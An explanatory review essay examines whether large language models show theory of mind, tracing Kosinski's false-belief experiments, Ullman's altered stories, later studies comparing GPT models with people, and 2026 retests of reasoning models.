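# Theory of Mind in Large Language Models: Do They Model Other Minds?

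## What is theory of mind, and what did Kosinski's tests of language models find?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 paper on whether chimpanzees have this ability, and *ToMBench* (2024), a set of tests for language models, still credits its definition to them. People rely on the ability in everyday life, such as when they see a colleague search the wrong drawer for a stapler and understand that the colleague thinks it is in there. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested young children for this understanding with short stories about people who are mistaken.

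More recently, researchers have given the same kind of story to large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word. When a story stops mid-sentence, the model assigns a probability to every word that could follow, and researchers can take the most probable word as its answer.

Early language models did badly on theory-of-mind tests. Then Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023) that OpenAI's then-newest model solved 93% of the test stories, about as many as nine-year-old children do. Within the year, Ullman, at Harvard, showed in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) that small changes to the stories made the same model fail.

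### The popcorn bag and the cat

The stories involve mistaken people because, if a character is right about the world, a child can predict what the character will do just by saying how things are, without thinking about the character at all. If the character is mistaken, the same approach can lead the child to the wrong prediction. A false-belief task is therefore a story in which a character believes something the reader knows to be untrue, followed by a question about what the character thinks or will do.

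Josef Perner, Susan Leekam and Heinz Wimmer introduced a classic false-belief test, the unexpected-contents task, in 1987. In this task, a container's label does not match its contents. In Kosinski's example, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag and reads the label. Because Sam has never seen the bag before and cannot see into it, Sam should believe that it holds chocolate.

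The other classic task, unexpected transfer, is older. Wimmer and Perner published it in 1983, and many people know it as the Sally-Anne test. In this task, somebody moves an object while the character is away. In Kosinski's version, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. Mark then moves the cat to a box and goes to work. When John comes back, he should look for the cat in the basket.

Kosinski gave each story to the model and had it complete three unfinished sentences, resetting it after each so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. The model was davinci-003, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. For the popcorn bag, one sentence checked the facts by having the model fill in what Sam sees when she opens the bag, and it gave "popcorn" a probability of 100%. Another asked for her belief directly ("She believes that the bag is full of"), and "chocolate" got 99%.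 Kosinski worried that this wording was a hint, since a story rarely mentions what somebody believes about a bag unless the belief is wrong. The last sentence therefore avoided the word "believes" and had the model fill in what Sam, delighted to have found the bag, loves eating. The right answer, "chocolate", got 82%, and "popcorn" got 14%. In the story about the cat, the model gave the basket 98% both for where John thinks the cat is and for where he will look.

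### The February 2023 preprint

Training data that covers most of the internet probably includes the Sally-Anne test, so Kosinski had research assistants who did not know his hypothesis write 20 new stories of each type. Each story had a reversed version, in which popcorn and chocolate (or box and basket) swapped places. A task counted as solved only if all six answers were right.

Models with up to 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) solved almost none of the tasks. The first full-sized GPT-3 and BLOOM, an open model of the same size, solved about 30%, below the 43% Kosinski quotes for five-year-olds. A version of GPT-3 from January 2022 reached 70%. Davinci-003 solved all 20 transfer tasks and 17 of the 20 contents tasks, for a total of 92.5%, which is the source of the headline figure.

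In the first of two further checks, Kosinski shuffled the words of a story 10,000 times to test whether certain words alone gave the answers away. Davinci-003 produced the right pattern of three answers for 3% of the shuffled popcorn stories and 11% of the shuffled cat stories, compared with the 12.5% expected from coin tosses. So the model needed intact sentences, not just the vocabulary, to answer correctly.

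In a second check, Kosinski fed in the cat story one sentence at a time and added a scene in which Mark moves the cat while John is watching. The probability the model assigned to John looking in the basket rose to 80% when John put the cat there, fell to 10% when Mark moved it in front of him, and rose again when John put it back. When Mark moved the cat in John's absence, the probability stayed high. A model that simply predicted John would look wherever he had last put the cat would not have produced the drop to 10%.

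But that was one story, and in all 40 tasks that made up the score, the protagonist was mistaken. A model that had learned the rule "in stories like this, the person is mistaken" could have earned full marks, and the score would not have shown that it was using this shortcut.

### Sixteen right answers out of sixteen

Kosinski posted seven versions of the preprint between February 2023 and November 2024. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the finished paper, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). Each of the 40 tasks now has a false-belief story and three true-belief controls, which are nearly identical stories in which the character's belief is correct. All four stories also have reversed versions. For each of the eight stories, the model answers one question about the facts and one about the character's belief, and it passes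 the task only if all 16 answers are right.

Blind guessing between two words would succeed once in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, tries. Under the six-answer rule of the first preprint it would have succeeded once in 64. Guessing was never the main worry, though, and the design matters more for what it does to simple rules. Here is how two of them fare on the belief question for the popcorn bag:

| Story | Label | Contents | Sam believes | Rule: name the label | Rule: name the true contents |
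|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | chocolate | popcorn | chocolate | right | wrong |
| Control: Sam sees what is inside | chocolate | popcorn | popcorn | wrong | right |
| Control: someone tells Sam | chocolate | popcorn | popcorn | wrong | right |
| Control: the label is correct | popcorn | popcorn | popcorn | right | right |

A model that always names the label fails two of the three controls, and one that always names the true contents fails the false-belief story. Assuming that the protagonist is always wrong would have passed the tests in the first preprint, but it fails all three controls. The reversed versions catch a model that merely prefers one of the two words. A model could still pass by following a more elaborate rule, which is to name the label unless Sam has looked inside or somebody has told her what is there. It is hard to say whether that rule is a trick or a small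 piece of theory of mind.

All-or-nothing scoring also gives models lower scores than counting individual answers would. If errors fell at random, a model with 98% of its answers right would pass about 72% of the tasks, and a model with 90% right would pass only 19%.

### The results, and what the stricter design did to them

Kosinski tested 11 models. GPT-1, GPT-2 and the small GPT-3 models passed none of the tasks. Davinci-003, the model highlighted in the first preprint, passed 20%, as did the March 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5-turbo. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 75%, with 90% on the contents tasks and 60% on the transfer tasks. These models have long since been replaced, and even GPT-4 did better on a different kind of test. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* reports that it matched adults on true-or-false questions about nested beliefs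 (what one person thinks another believes).

Kosinski matches the 75% to six-year-old children, but the comparison is loose. The children's figures come from a 2001 meta-analysis of 178 studies. Children in such studies usually had puppets or drawings to help them, often only had to answer yes or no, and didn't have to give sixteen correct answers in a row. The first preprint used children's scores from a different study and put davinci-003, at around 90%, level with nine-year-olds. After the switch to the meta-analysis, a revised version put the same model, still at around 90%, level with seven-year-olds.

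The most informative result in the paper is probably the decline in davinci-003's performance as the test got harder. It solved 90% of the original stories, 60% after Kosinski corrected them on his reviewers' advice, and 20% once the controls were added. Kosinski at one point attributes the whole fall from 90% to 20% to the controls, but his own figures show a 30-point drop before they were added.

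The fall from 60% to 20% could mean that davinci-003 tended to treat every protagonist as mistaken, which is the obvious explanation, or that it was just unreliable. The controls raise the number of answers that must all be right from 4 to 16, and if errors were random, that alone would reduce a 60% pass rate to 0.6⁴, or 13%. Errors in such tasks are surely not random, so 13% is not a prediction, but we can't tell from the pass rates which explanation is right. Either way, the claim about nine-year-olds did not hold for davinci-003, the model that inspired it.

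GPT-4's score fell from 95% to 75%, and Kosinski takes the smaller drop as a sign that its answers were robust. That seems fair if the concern is that GPT-4 always assumes the protagonist is wrong, because a model that did so would have scored close to zero.

He also notes that the models' scores on the two types of task are almost perfectly correlated (0.98), and suggests that one underlying ability, such as detecting false beliefs, drives both. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the 11 models scored zero on everything and the biggest scored well on everything, so any skill that improves with model size would produce a similar correlation. GPT-4 scored 90% on one type and 60% on the other, which does not suggest a single ability that works equally well on all false-belief tasks.

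### A by-product of language?

Kosinski's explanation starts with the human writing that models are trained on, which is full of people who want, suspect and wrongly assume things. To continue a sentence like his "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy", it helps to separate what each person believes from what is true. Because training rewards good predictions, it may also reward any internal mechanism that keeps track of beliefs. He cites earlier examples of unplanned abilities in image models that learned to count and text models that learned to translate.

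Kosinski also cites evidence from humans that links language to theory of mind. Children with better language do better on theory-of-mind tests, people who grew up with very little language acquire theory of mind late, and the brain regions for the two overlap. This makes it plausible that language teaches theory of mind, but it does not show that language is enough. Children also spend their early years among people whose beliefs and wishes affect them, while a language model has only text.

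Critics have offered two other explanations for the scores. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) grants that parts of theory of mind can emerge from learning a language, but attributes the models' success mostly to having the tests in their training data. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to PNAS, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue that performance jumped so suddenly in the newer models that they think it likely developers trained or engineered those models to solve such tasks, which would mean the ability was not a by-product of learning language.

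Kosinski had anticipated the objection that models might be recalling stories they had already seen. He writes that his stories were new, and that a model that remembered similar ones would still have to adapt its memories to the controls and the reversed versions. He also thinks that children and models alike learn the ability from exposure to stories about mistaken people. This is a good answer to the charge of plain recall, but a weaker one to the suspicion of deliberate training, because a developer could have trained a model on controls as well. In 2023 Kosinski could say only that he saw no sign of such training, and Pang and colleagues infer it from the jump in scores without direct evidence.

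### The dilemma

In the first preprint, Kosinski argued that if davinci-003 solved the tasks by using patterns in language, without theory of mind, then the psychologists who wrote the tests had missed those patterns, and children may have been using them too. Decades of research on children would then need to be re-examined. On this argument, one must accept either that the models have theory of mind or that the tests do not measure it. Ullman, who describes the dilemma in nearly the same terms, says Kosinski accepts the tests and credits the models with theory of mind. Ullman rejects the choice, arguing that one can trust the tests for people and still doubt that a machine that passes them has theory of mind.

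The dilemma has some force against anyone who used to treat the false-belief task as proof of theory of mind. It is weaker against a psychologist who treats a pass as one piece of evidence among several, since a five-year-old who passes also lies, keeps secrets and teases. By 2024 Kosinski was more inclined to explain different correct answers in different ways. He thinks some probably came from memory and others from chance or unnoticed patterns, and he asks readers to consider that some came from tracking what the protagonist believes.

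### From one neuron to a whole brain

The standard argument against counting that tracking as theory of mind comes from the philosopher John Searle. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese uses a book of instructions to answer Chinese messages so well that people outside think a Chinese speaker is in the room. The person understands none of the messages, and Searle concludes that a computer running a program understands nothing either.

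Kosinski agrees that the person in the Chinese Room does not understand Chinese, but he denies that the room resembles a neural network. He argues that it is more like a single neuron, which takes in signals and passes on others by rule. A Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though none of the neurons in their brain does. Suppose each neuron were replaced with a tiny Chinese Room, whose operator follows instructions that reproduce exactly what the neuron did. The brain would behave as before, and Kosinski holds that it would still understand Chinese and have theory of mind.

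Kosinski then imagines starting with one such room and adding more until millions form a layered network. The network is trained to predict the next word of Chinese texts, and at some stage it solves false-belief tasks. Rooms are then added and rearranged until the network is a perfect copy of the speaker's brain. Since a single room has no theory of mind and the finished copy does, the ability must appear somewhere along the way. Kosinski leaves readers to decide whether it appears before, with or after success on the tests.

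Anyone who follows Searle will reject the first step and say that a perfect copy of a brain's behaviour might still understand nothing. For those who accept that step, the argument removes one objection, that a thing made of rule-following parts cannot have a mind. It does not show where GPT-4 falls between a word predictor and a copy of a brain. The two are far apart, and "adding and rearranging" covers everything that a brain has and a language model lacks.

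Kosinski thinks it matters little in practice whether a machine really tracks beliefs or only behaves as if it does, because either way it will be better at giving advice and at deceiving people.

### How the wording changed

Kosinski softened his claims between the first and final versions of his paper. The first title said that theory of mind (ToM) "may have spontaneously emerged". In February 2023 he wrote that the results, though they called for caution, suggested that recent models "possess the ability to impute unobservable mental states to others". A year later he called emergence an "intriguing possibility", and the abstract of the final version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, describes a "ToM-like ability" that may be an "unintended by-product". The softening was uneven, since the first abstract already used "ToM-like" despite the much bolder title. It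 also didn't last outside the journal. In January 2025, PsyPost's *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability* quoted Kosinski as saying that language models "are, in essence, models of the human mind".

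## Do small changes to the stories refute the claim?

Ullman responded to Kosinski's first preprint in February 2023, the month it appeared. He took two of the stories, the popcorn bag and the cat in the basket, and wrote four perturbations of each. A perturbation is a small change to a test story that alters the right answer or should leave it easy to find. He gave the eight new stories to davinci-003, the model that had done best in Kosinski's tests, with the same kind of unfinished sentences. In nearly all the new stories the character has the facts, so a model that tracks what people know should change its answer, but davinci-003 mostly gave the same answer as before.

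### Eight changed stories

In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label. The bag is described as transparent, with its contents visible, so the label shouldn't fool her. But when asked what she believes is in the bag, the model gave "chocolate" 95% and "popcorn" 0%.

The model correctly answered the other question, about what Sam loves eating, favoring "popcorn" by 58% to 36%. Ullman had at first reported that both answers were wrong, but he later traced this error to a stray double space before "Sam finds the bag", which had put "chocolate" ahead with 53%. A model whose answer depends on an extra space is hardly reasoning about Sam, but a failure on one wording may not mean much either.

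In another story, Sam fills the bag with popcorn herself, writes a label and sticks it on. She looks at the bag, cannot see inside, and reads the label, which says "chocolate". The model assigned a probability of 87% to Sam believing that the bag is full of chocolate. Ullman wrote this story as an extreme case after noticing in several versions that the label had a strong effect when the character read it at the end.

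The simplest change keeps the cat story almost the same but asks about Mark, the other man. Mark moved the cat from the basket to the box, so he should think it is in the box. The model gave a 99% probability that he thinks it is in the basket. For where he will look, it gave 54% to the basket and 43% to the box.

The other five went like this:

| Change to the story | Wrong answer | What the character believes | What Sam loves eating, or where John will look |
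|---|---|---|---|
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% | 78% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag holds popcorn, and she believes the friend | chocolate | 97% | 81% |
| The containers are a glass chest and a transparent plastic box | chest | 94% | 90% |
| The cat sits on the basket and then on the box, and John looks around the room | basket | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say that he is going to move the cat | basket | 97% | 94% |

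The version in which Sam cannot read is a slightly unfair test, because she has no idea what is in the bag and "popcorn" would be wrong too. Ullman also varied the glass chest story. In one version John looks carefully around the room, and in another the cat's tail sticks out of an opaque box. The model still got both wrong.

### How much should a failure count?

Ullman argues that the eight failures should outweigh the average, rather than be dismissed as outliers because Kosinski's model had solved nearly all of its 40 tasks. He gives the example of a machine that answers 100 questions like 3 × 7 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. We wouldn't average these results and conclude that the machine is 99% of the way to multiplying. We would guess that it memorised the small products, since a general method for multiplying would also work on the big one.

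I find that the example holds for an unstated reason, which is that 213 × 261 requires only multiplication, and people who can multiply get it right.

A changed story is as good a test as the original only if it tests nothing but the tracking of beliefs and ordinary people pass it. The story about Mark seems to meet both conditions, since it adds no new objects or facts and only asks about a different person. The stories with transparent containers are more doubtful because they also test whether the model knows which materials people can see through. Ullman concedes that the failure on the story about the cat on the basket could similarly come from poor understanding of the scene.

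Even where the multiplication argument works, it shows only that the model lacks a general method. A pupil who can do 3 × 7 but not 213 × 261 still knows some multiplication. So the eight failures are strong evidence against the claim that davinci-003 had the theory of mind of a nine-year-old, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it had acquired part of the ability.

Ullman's other argument offers a way out of Kosinski's dilemma even if future models pass every test, which he thought quite possible. He says that when we judge whether somebody has a mind, we also consider how their behaviour comes about. We can ignore a recorded "have a nice day" triggered by a motion detector, but ignoring a person who said it would be rude. Similarly, a pass can mean less from a model than from a child, who has learned from vastly less language.

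This argument seems partly right. But we ignore the recording because we know how it works, and nobody knew how davinci-003 arrived at its answers, so the argument justifies only doubt. Ullman also wants researchers to start from a strong presumption against theory of mind in machines, because people readily see minds where there are none. Together, his two arguments give failures a lot of weight and passes very little, so no test score could ever change a sceptic's mind, though evidence about what happens inside the model could. Ullman does not rule that out, as he believes that machines can in principle have any human mental ability.

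He also chose not to turn his perturbations into a large test set, because developers could then train models on it. In a footnote, he apologises to future researchers for publishing even the eight in the paper.

### Kosinski's replies

Kosinski objects that Ullman picked two tasks out of 40 and wrote eight stories that the model failed. He argues that a few failures don't prove that the model can't solve any tasks, and don't show what share of them it solves. That is true, but Ullman was asking why the model passes, not how often, and a few well-chosen failures can be enough to answer that. Davinci-003 also scored low once Kosinski added true-belief controls, which is roughly what Ullman's examples would lead us to expect.

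He has a better reply about transparency. Poor children once failed an item on an intelligence test because they had never heard of a regatta, which didn't show that they couldn't reason. Likewise, a model that fails the transparent bag story may not understand transparency. This could explain failures on the stories with see-through containers, but not on the one where Sam wrote the label herself or the one involving Mark.

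Kosinski's final tasks also include controls that resemble Ullman's stories, and GPT-4 usually passed them. It gave "popcorn" 88.5% when Sam looked inside the bag before reading the label, and 99.6% when a cousin phoned to tell her what was in the bag.

The match is not exact, though. In Ullman's story, a friend tells Sam what is in the bag before she sees it, so she reads the label last. In Kosinski's, a cousin phones after Sam has read the label, so she hears the truth last. Kosinski's version is probably easier, given what Ullman noticed about late labels. GPT-4 was less certain when Sam looked inside first and read the label afterwards, which fits this explanation, although it is only one story. The final tasks also include no transparent containers and no questions about what the person who moved the object thinks.

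### Which step goes wrong?

To test whether the models fail because they don't understand transparency, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, rewrote the transparent-container story to spell out one missing step at a time. If a model improves when the text supplies a step, it was probably failing to take that step on its own. They used 14 scenarios, ran each version of each scenario 20 times, and had the models choose between two words, such as "ice cream" (the contents) and "jam" (the label).

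| What the story says | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

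Guessing would score 50%, so the models' 20% shows that they systematically chose the answer on the label. Explaining transparency did not improve their scores. Saying that the character looks at the container helped somewhat, and saying that she recognises the contents raised GPT-4's score to 90%.

Pi and colleagues then checked whether any extra sentence of this sort would have had the same effect. GPT-4 scored 27% when the character recognised what the label said and 56% when she "visualizes" what is inside. So the content of the sentence mattered, as well as its length and its mention of a mental state.

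These results weaken Kosinski's regatta reply, at least for the 2023 models that Pi and colleagues tested. They can't rule out that GPT-4 had a poor grasp of transparency, but telling it that anyone could see inside made no difference. It failed to infer that someone who looks at something knows what it is. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, read the study as showing gaps in the models' knowledge of a world they have never seen, more than a failure to represent beliefs. That reading is generous, because working out what people know from what they can see is arguably a central part of theory of mind, as Pi and colleagues point out. They conclude that the models do something more sophisticated than matching patterns but less robust than what people do.

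### People fail half of them too

Ullman assumed that his changes wouldn't trouble anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues tested this assumption on 757 people, in a side study to the much larger comparison in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024). They added the side study after an anonymous reviewer complained that their stories all followed the same formula. The reviewer had given GPT-4 a story in which Beth only thinks about moving Anna's concert tickets while Anna is away, and moves them once Anna is back. GPT-4 got it wrong, though the reviewer suspected that psychologists skimming the text might too.

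The researchers adapted Ullman's four changes to the cat story and wrote matching versions about a carton of juice and a tin of biscuits. About 50 people answered each story, with each person seeing only one. According to the paper's supplement, people failed the stories with transparent containers and those with "on" instead of "in", tending to say that the character would look where he or she had left the object. They did better when the mover had told the character about the move and when the question was about the mover. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed the transparent and "on" stories, but unlike people, they failed the stories in which the character had been told as well.

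In both kinds of story that people failed, the character can find out about the move only after coming back into the room. The phone call, by contrast, reaches John while he is still away. The wording may also have misled people. Each story ends with a statement that the character doesn't know what happened in the room, followed by a question about where he or she will look on coming home. People would naturally take this as a question about the moment the character walks in. In the "on" stories the character does look around the room, but the reminder that he or she doesn't know what happened comes straight afterwards.

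The reviewer was not satisfied and returned to multiplication in the published peer review, arguing that human mistakes do not excuse a machine that fails new multiplication problems. People may know how to multiply and still make mistakes, and their mistakes may differ in kind from the machine's. The reviewer added that the original Sally-Anne test also depends on physical understanding, such as knowing that Sally cannot see into a room she has left.

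Failing these two kinds of story is poor evidence against theory of mind, because people with a working theory of mind fail them too. The reviewer is right, though, that these human mistakes don't show that the models have theory of mind. People did better on the story in which John gets a phone call, but GPT-4 failed it. Strachan and colleagues tested only unexpected-transfer stories, so their study gives no human score for the transparent popcorn bag.

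### The 2026 retest

The models in these studies date from 2023. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (January 2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn repeated this kind of test with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini, and Claude with its reasoning switched on and off. Ullman's stories had been online for years, so they wrote new ones. In one, a see-through shoe box labelled "nike shoes" holds children's toys. In another, a driver who cannot read comes to a road sign.

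The reasoning models passed most of the altered stories. On the ten questions about misleading labels, the road sign and the phone call, Claude got full marks with reasoning and the equivalent of seven out of ten without it. The other three scored between 8.5 and 9. Without reasoning, Claude repeated davinci-003's mistake about a label that the character had written himself, explaining that the label "would override his memory of what he put inside". When asked why, it changed its answer and got half marks.

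De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps models find answers already within their reach more reliably, but does not give them a new form of theory of mind. The comparison between the two versions of Claude is consistent with this, but it rests on one story for each kind of change. De Haan and colleagues also wrote a version of the story about Mark, probably the cleanest of Ullman's eight, but report no scores for it.

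Nearly all the models failed the other two stories. In one, a flower moves from a transparent bag of water to an aquarium while its owner, Adu, is at school. In the other, it moves from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase. The four reasoning models gave 16 answers, of which 14 scored zero and two, both from GPT-5, got half marks. De Haan and colleagues suggest that seeing why the change matters requires picturing the scene, which comes easily to people but not to language models.

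A simpler possibility is that the expected answer is wrong, or at least debatable. Neither story says that Adu looks around, whereas Ullman's "on" story had a sentence for this. Both stories say that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and one question asks where he "will look for" the flower, as if he hadn't spotted it yet. The models gave the same answers that Strachan's participants had given for very similar stories. Without human scores for the new versions, we can't infer much from the zeros about what the models lack. The story about the see-through shoe box is more informative. It says that you can see what is inside, and the reasoning models correctly concluded that Jake knows about the toys, which GPT-4 had failed to do.

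*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a far larger test, with 12 transfer stories in 16 versions each, half of them true-belief controls. The researchers searched the training data of the OLMo models to make sure that the stories weren't in it. People answered 83% of the false-belief questions correctly, so they make mistakes even on the ordinary version.

The more worrying evidence in de Haan and colleagues is a set of scores from a 2025 study by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues, on reworded Sally-Anne-style stories. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview got 100% of the false-belief questions right but only 36% of the true-belief ones. For o3-mini at its highest effort, the figures were 99.5% and 28.5%. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, did worse on the false-belief questions (38.5%) than on the true-belief ones (80.5%). A model that treated every story of this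 kind as a false-belief task would score much as o1-preview and o3-mini did. Claude's reasoning about the flower on the chest is consistent with this, since it included the phrase "a classic false belief task" but nothing about whether Adu would see the flower when he walked in.

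## How do models compare with people across many tests, and what does a pass prove?

The people who failed half of the Ullman-style stories were in a side study. The main part of *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compares people with three models on five tests. A shortcut that works on one kind of story probably won't work on all five tests, so good scores on all of them are harder to attribute to shortcuts than a good score on false-belief tasks alone.

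One of the five is an unexpected-transfer false-belief test. The hinting test is about indirect requests, as when a friend by a closed window remarks that it is hot. The irony test requires telling ironic remarks from sincere ones, and the strange stories require explaining more complicated behaviour, such as misleading someone on purpose. In a faux pas story, a character says something hurtful without realising it.

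Strachan and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in April 2023 and LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, that autumn. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats. A new chat carries over nothing from the last, so the researchers treated every chat like a new participant. About 50 people took each test, 250 in all. (The study's total of 1,907 people also includes those in the side study and 900 in a follow-up.) Compared with people, the models did as follows:

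| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | level | level | level |
| Irony | better | worse | worse |
| Hinting | better | level | worse |
| Strange stories | better | level | worse |
| Faux pas | worse | much worse | better |

Models and people both scored close to perfect on the false-belief test, so it could hardly have shown a difference between them. GPT-4 did clearly better than people on the strange stories, but its lead on irony and hinting was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04 on both).

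Four of the tests are publicly available, so the models may have been trained on them. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote new items for those four, with the same logic but different details. GPT-4 did about as well on the new items as on the old ones. GPT-3.5 did worse on the new faux pas stories, but its scores on the old ones were already close to zero.

Keller and Eisenmann repeat the criticism that GPT-4 may simply have memorised the published tests, but they don't mention the new test items, which answer much of it. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, the reviewer with the concert-ticket story raised an objection that is harder to answer. The reviewer said that even the new false-belief stories follow the old formula, and a model that has learned the formula doesn't need to have seen the particular story. Keller and Eisenmann also note that GPT-4 scored about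 10 percentage points below people on *ToMBench*, which its makers wrote from scratch.

### Did Lisa know that the curtains were new?

GPT-4's one failure, on the faux pas test, was the most informative result. In one of the stories, Jill has just moved house and bought new curtains. She has just put them up when her best friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. Most readers conclude that Lisa doesn't realise the curtains are new.

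The scored question was whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both recognised that the remark would hurt, but they usually answered this question by saying the story did not give enough information. Only two of 349 responses were that the speaker knew.

Strictly speaking, the models' answers were defensible, because the story leaves out what Lisa knows. The researchers first used a different story as their example, in which a character called Uncle Tom may or may not know that a pie is an apple pie. A different reviewer raised the same doubt as ChatGPT about that story, and people averaged only 78% on it. The researchers replaced it in the paper with the curtain story, on which people averaged 92%.

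Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations for GPT-4's answers. The model might be unable to infer what Lisa knew. It might produce the right explanation alongside others but be unable to choose among them. Or it might identify the most likely explanation but be too cautious to commit to it.

To find out, they asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't. A model that couldn't infer her state of mind should still fail, and one that couldn't choose between the two possibilities should call them equally plausible. GPT-4 gave the expected answer every time. GPT-3.5 also improved, although it still missed the faux pas in about 9% of cases. These results favour the third explanation.

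But "didn't know" was the right answer for every one of these stories, so a model that always assumed ignorance would have earned a perfect score and beaten people on the original test, as LLaMA2-70B did. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories in three variants each: the remark suggests that the speaker doesn't know, suggests that the speaker does, or, in the neutral variant, gives no indication either way.

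LLaMA2-70B failed this check. Its answers did not differ significantly between the neutral stories and those in which the speaker seemed to know, and it reported an offensive remark in every story, even the harmless ones. It probably outscored people on the earlier test because the same answer was right for every story.

GPT-4 passed because its answers shifted in the right direction in both variants. In the neutral stories, 42 of its 90 answers were uncertain, compared with 28 of 303 human answers. An uncertain answer seems better when the story gives no evidence either way. But GPT-4 was also uncertain in 17 of 90 cases even when the remark implied that the speaker knew, while none of the 298 human answers were.

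The concert-ticket reviewer had asked GPT-4 the questions without a story. It nearly always answered yes when asked whether somebody had said something they shouldn't have, which suggests that a faux pas test needs some stories without a faux pas. It also nearly always answered yes when asked whether the speaker had probably known. Yes would be the wrong answer to that question in every faux pas story, so a habit of saying yes can't explain GPT-4's perfect score on the reworded question.

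Strachan and colleagues suspect that the caution came from the training OpenAI used to stop the model from making things up. The same reviewer objected that such a cautious model should also fail the hinting test, because understanding a hint requires going beyond the words too. Strachan and colleagues reply in the published paper that the hinting test allows open-ended speculation, while the faux pas question requires the model to commit to an answer. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not include a version of GPT-4 without the extra training, which would have been the obvious comparison.

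Results also depend on how a test is scored. In *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 scored 92% on a faux pas test, close to the 95% scored by neurotypical adults. That test awards up to six points per story, so one overcautious answer lowers the score only a little, whereas Strachan and colleagues counted only the question about what the speaker knew.

### Equal scores on unequal tasks

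A perfect score on false-belief tests may also mean less for a model than for a person. In the story about John's cat, the hard part for people is setting aside their own knowledge that the cat is now in the box, not remembering that John left it in the basket. Strachan and colleagues suggest that a language model has nothing to set aside, because it has no body to steer through the world and perhaps no viewpoint of its own.

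Nested beliefs are difficult in another way, because the reader has to track several minds separately. The stories in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* involve up to six mental states at once. GPT-4, as of January 2024, judged 89% of the statements correctly, compared with 90% for people. The abstract says GPT-4 exceeded people at the sixth order (93% against 82%), but that difference was not statistically significant in the paper's own test. People's lead at the fifth order (98% against 82%) was significant.

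### The same answers or the same method?

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) argues that researchers disagree largely because "having" theory of mind can mean two things. It can mean behaviour matching, which is giving the same answers as people by any means, or computation matching, which is reaching those answers by the same kind of process. The machine in Ullman's example, which had only memorised the products of small numbers, would match the behaviour but not the computation.

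They illustrate the difference with the mirror test, which psychologists use on children and animals. The experimenter marks a child's forehead with a red dot and shows her a mirror. If she reaches for her own forehead and not for the reflection, the experimenter concludes that she recognises herself. Suppose an engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors detect a red dot. The robot passes, and the engineer poses a dilemma of the same form as Kosinski's: either the robot recognises itself or the test was never valid for people. Neither has to be true, since the robot passed by a rule that we have no reason to think children use.

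The comparison is a little unfair to language models, because the engineer wrote the robot's rule for this one test and a blue dot would defeat it. Kosinski's true-belief controls and the three-variant faux pas stories detect simple rules of that sort, and GPT-4 did well on both. A better rule is harder to detect. As *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out, a person or model that assumes people look for things where they last saw them can pass the Sally-Anne test without attributing any beliefs.

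According to Hu and colleagues, supporters and critics of theory of mind in models often test different things, so both can be right. Most of the supporting evidence shows that models' answers match people's. Critics alter the stories to find out whether the method behind the answers is human-like and carries over to new cases. Hu and colleagues also repeat Ullman's worry that training on published failures can remove those failures without changing the method, and they warn that a heavily altered story may test general reasoning more than theory of mind.

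The distinction is useful, but computation matching is hard to apply as a standard because psychologists don't agree on how people understand other minds. Some think people reason from a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions. Others think people simulate the other person's decision with their own minds, or read mental states more directly from what they can observe. Until psychologists settle this, nobody can say exactly what a model would have to match.

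*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* defends a standard in between, under which the model's process can differ from the human one as long as it is general and robust. This is probably the standard that matters for predicting what a model will do in an unfamiliar situation.

### What would count as enough evidence?

In their letter about Kosinski's paper, Pang and colleagues say that success on isolated tasks is not enough. They cite research on animal minds, in which scientists have gradually ruled out simpler explanations and gathered several kinds of evidence that support the same conclusion. They want language models tested on tasks whose patterns, not just names and objects, differ radically from those in the published literature. The five tests of Strachan and colleagues provide some of this converging evidence, but their new items don't use new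 patterns, since the researchers deliberately kept the logic of the old ones.

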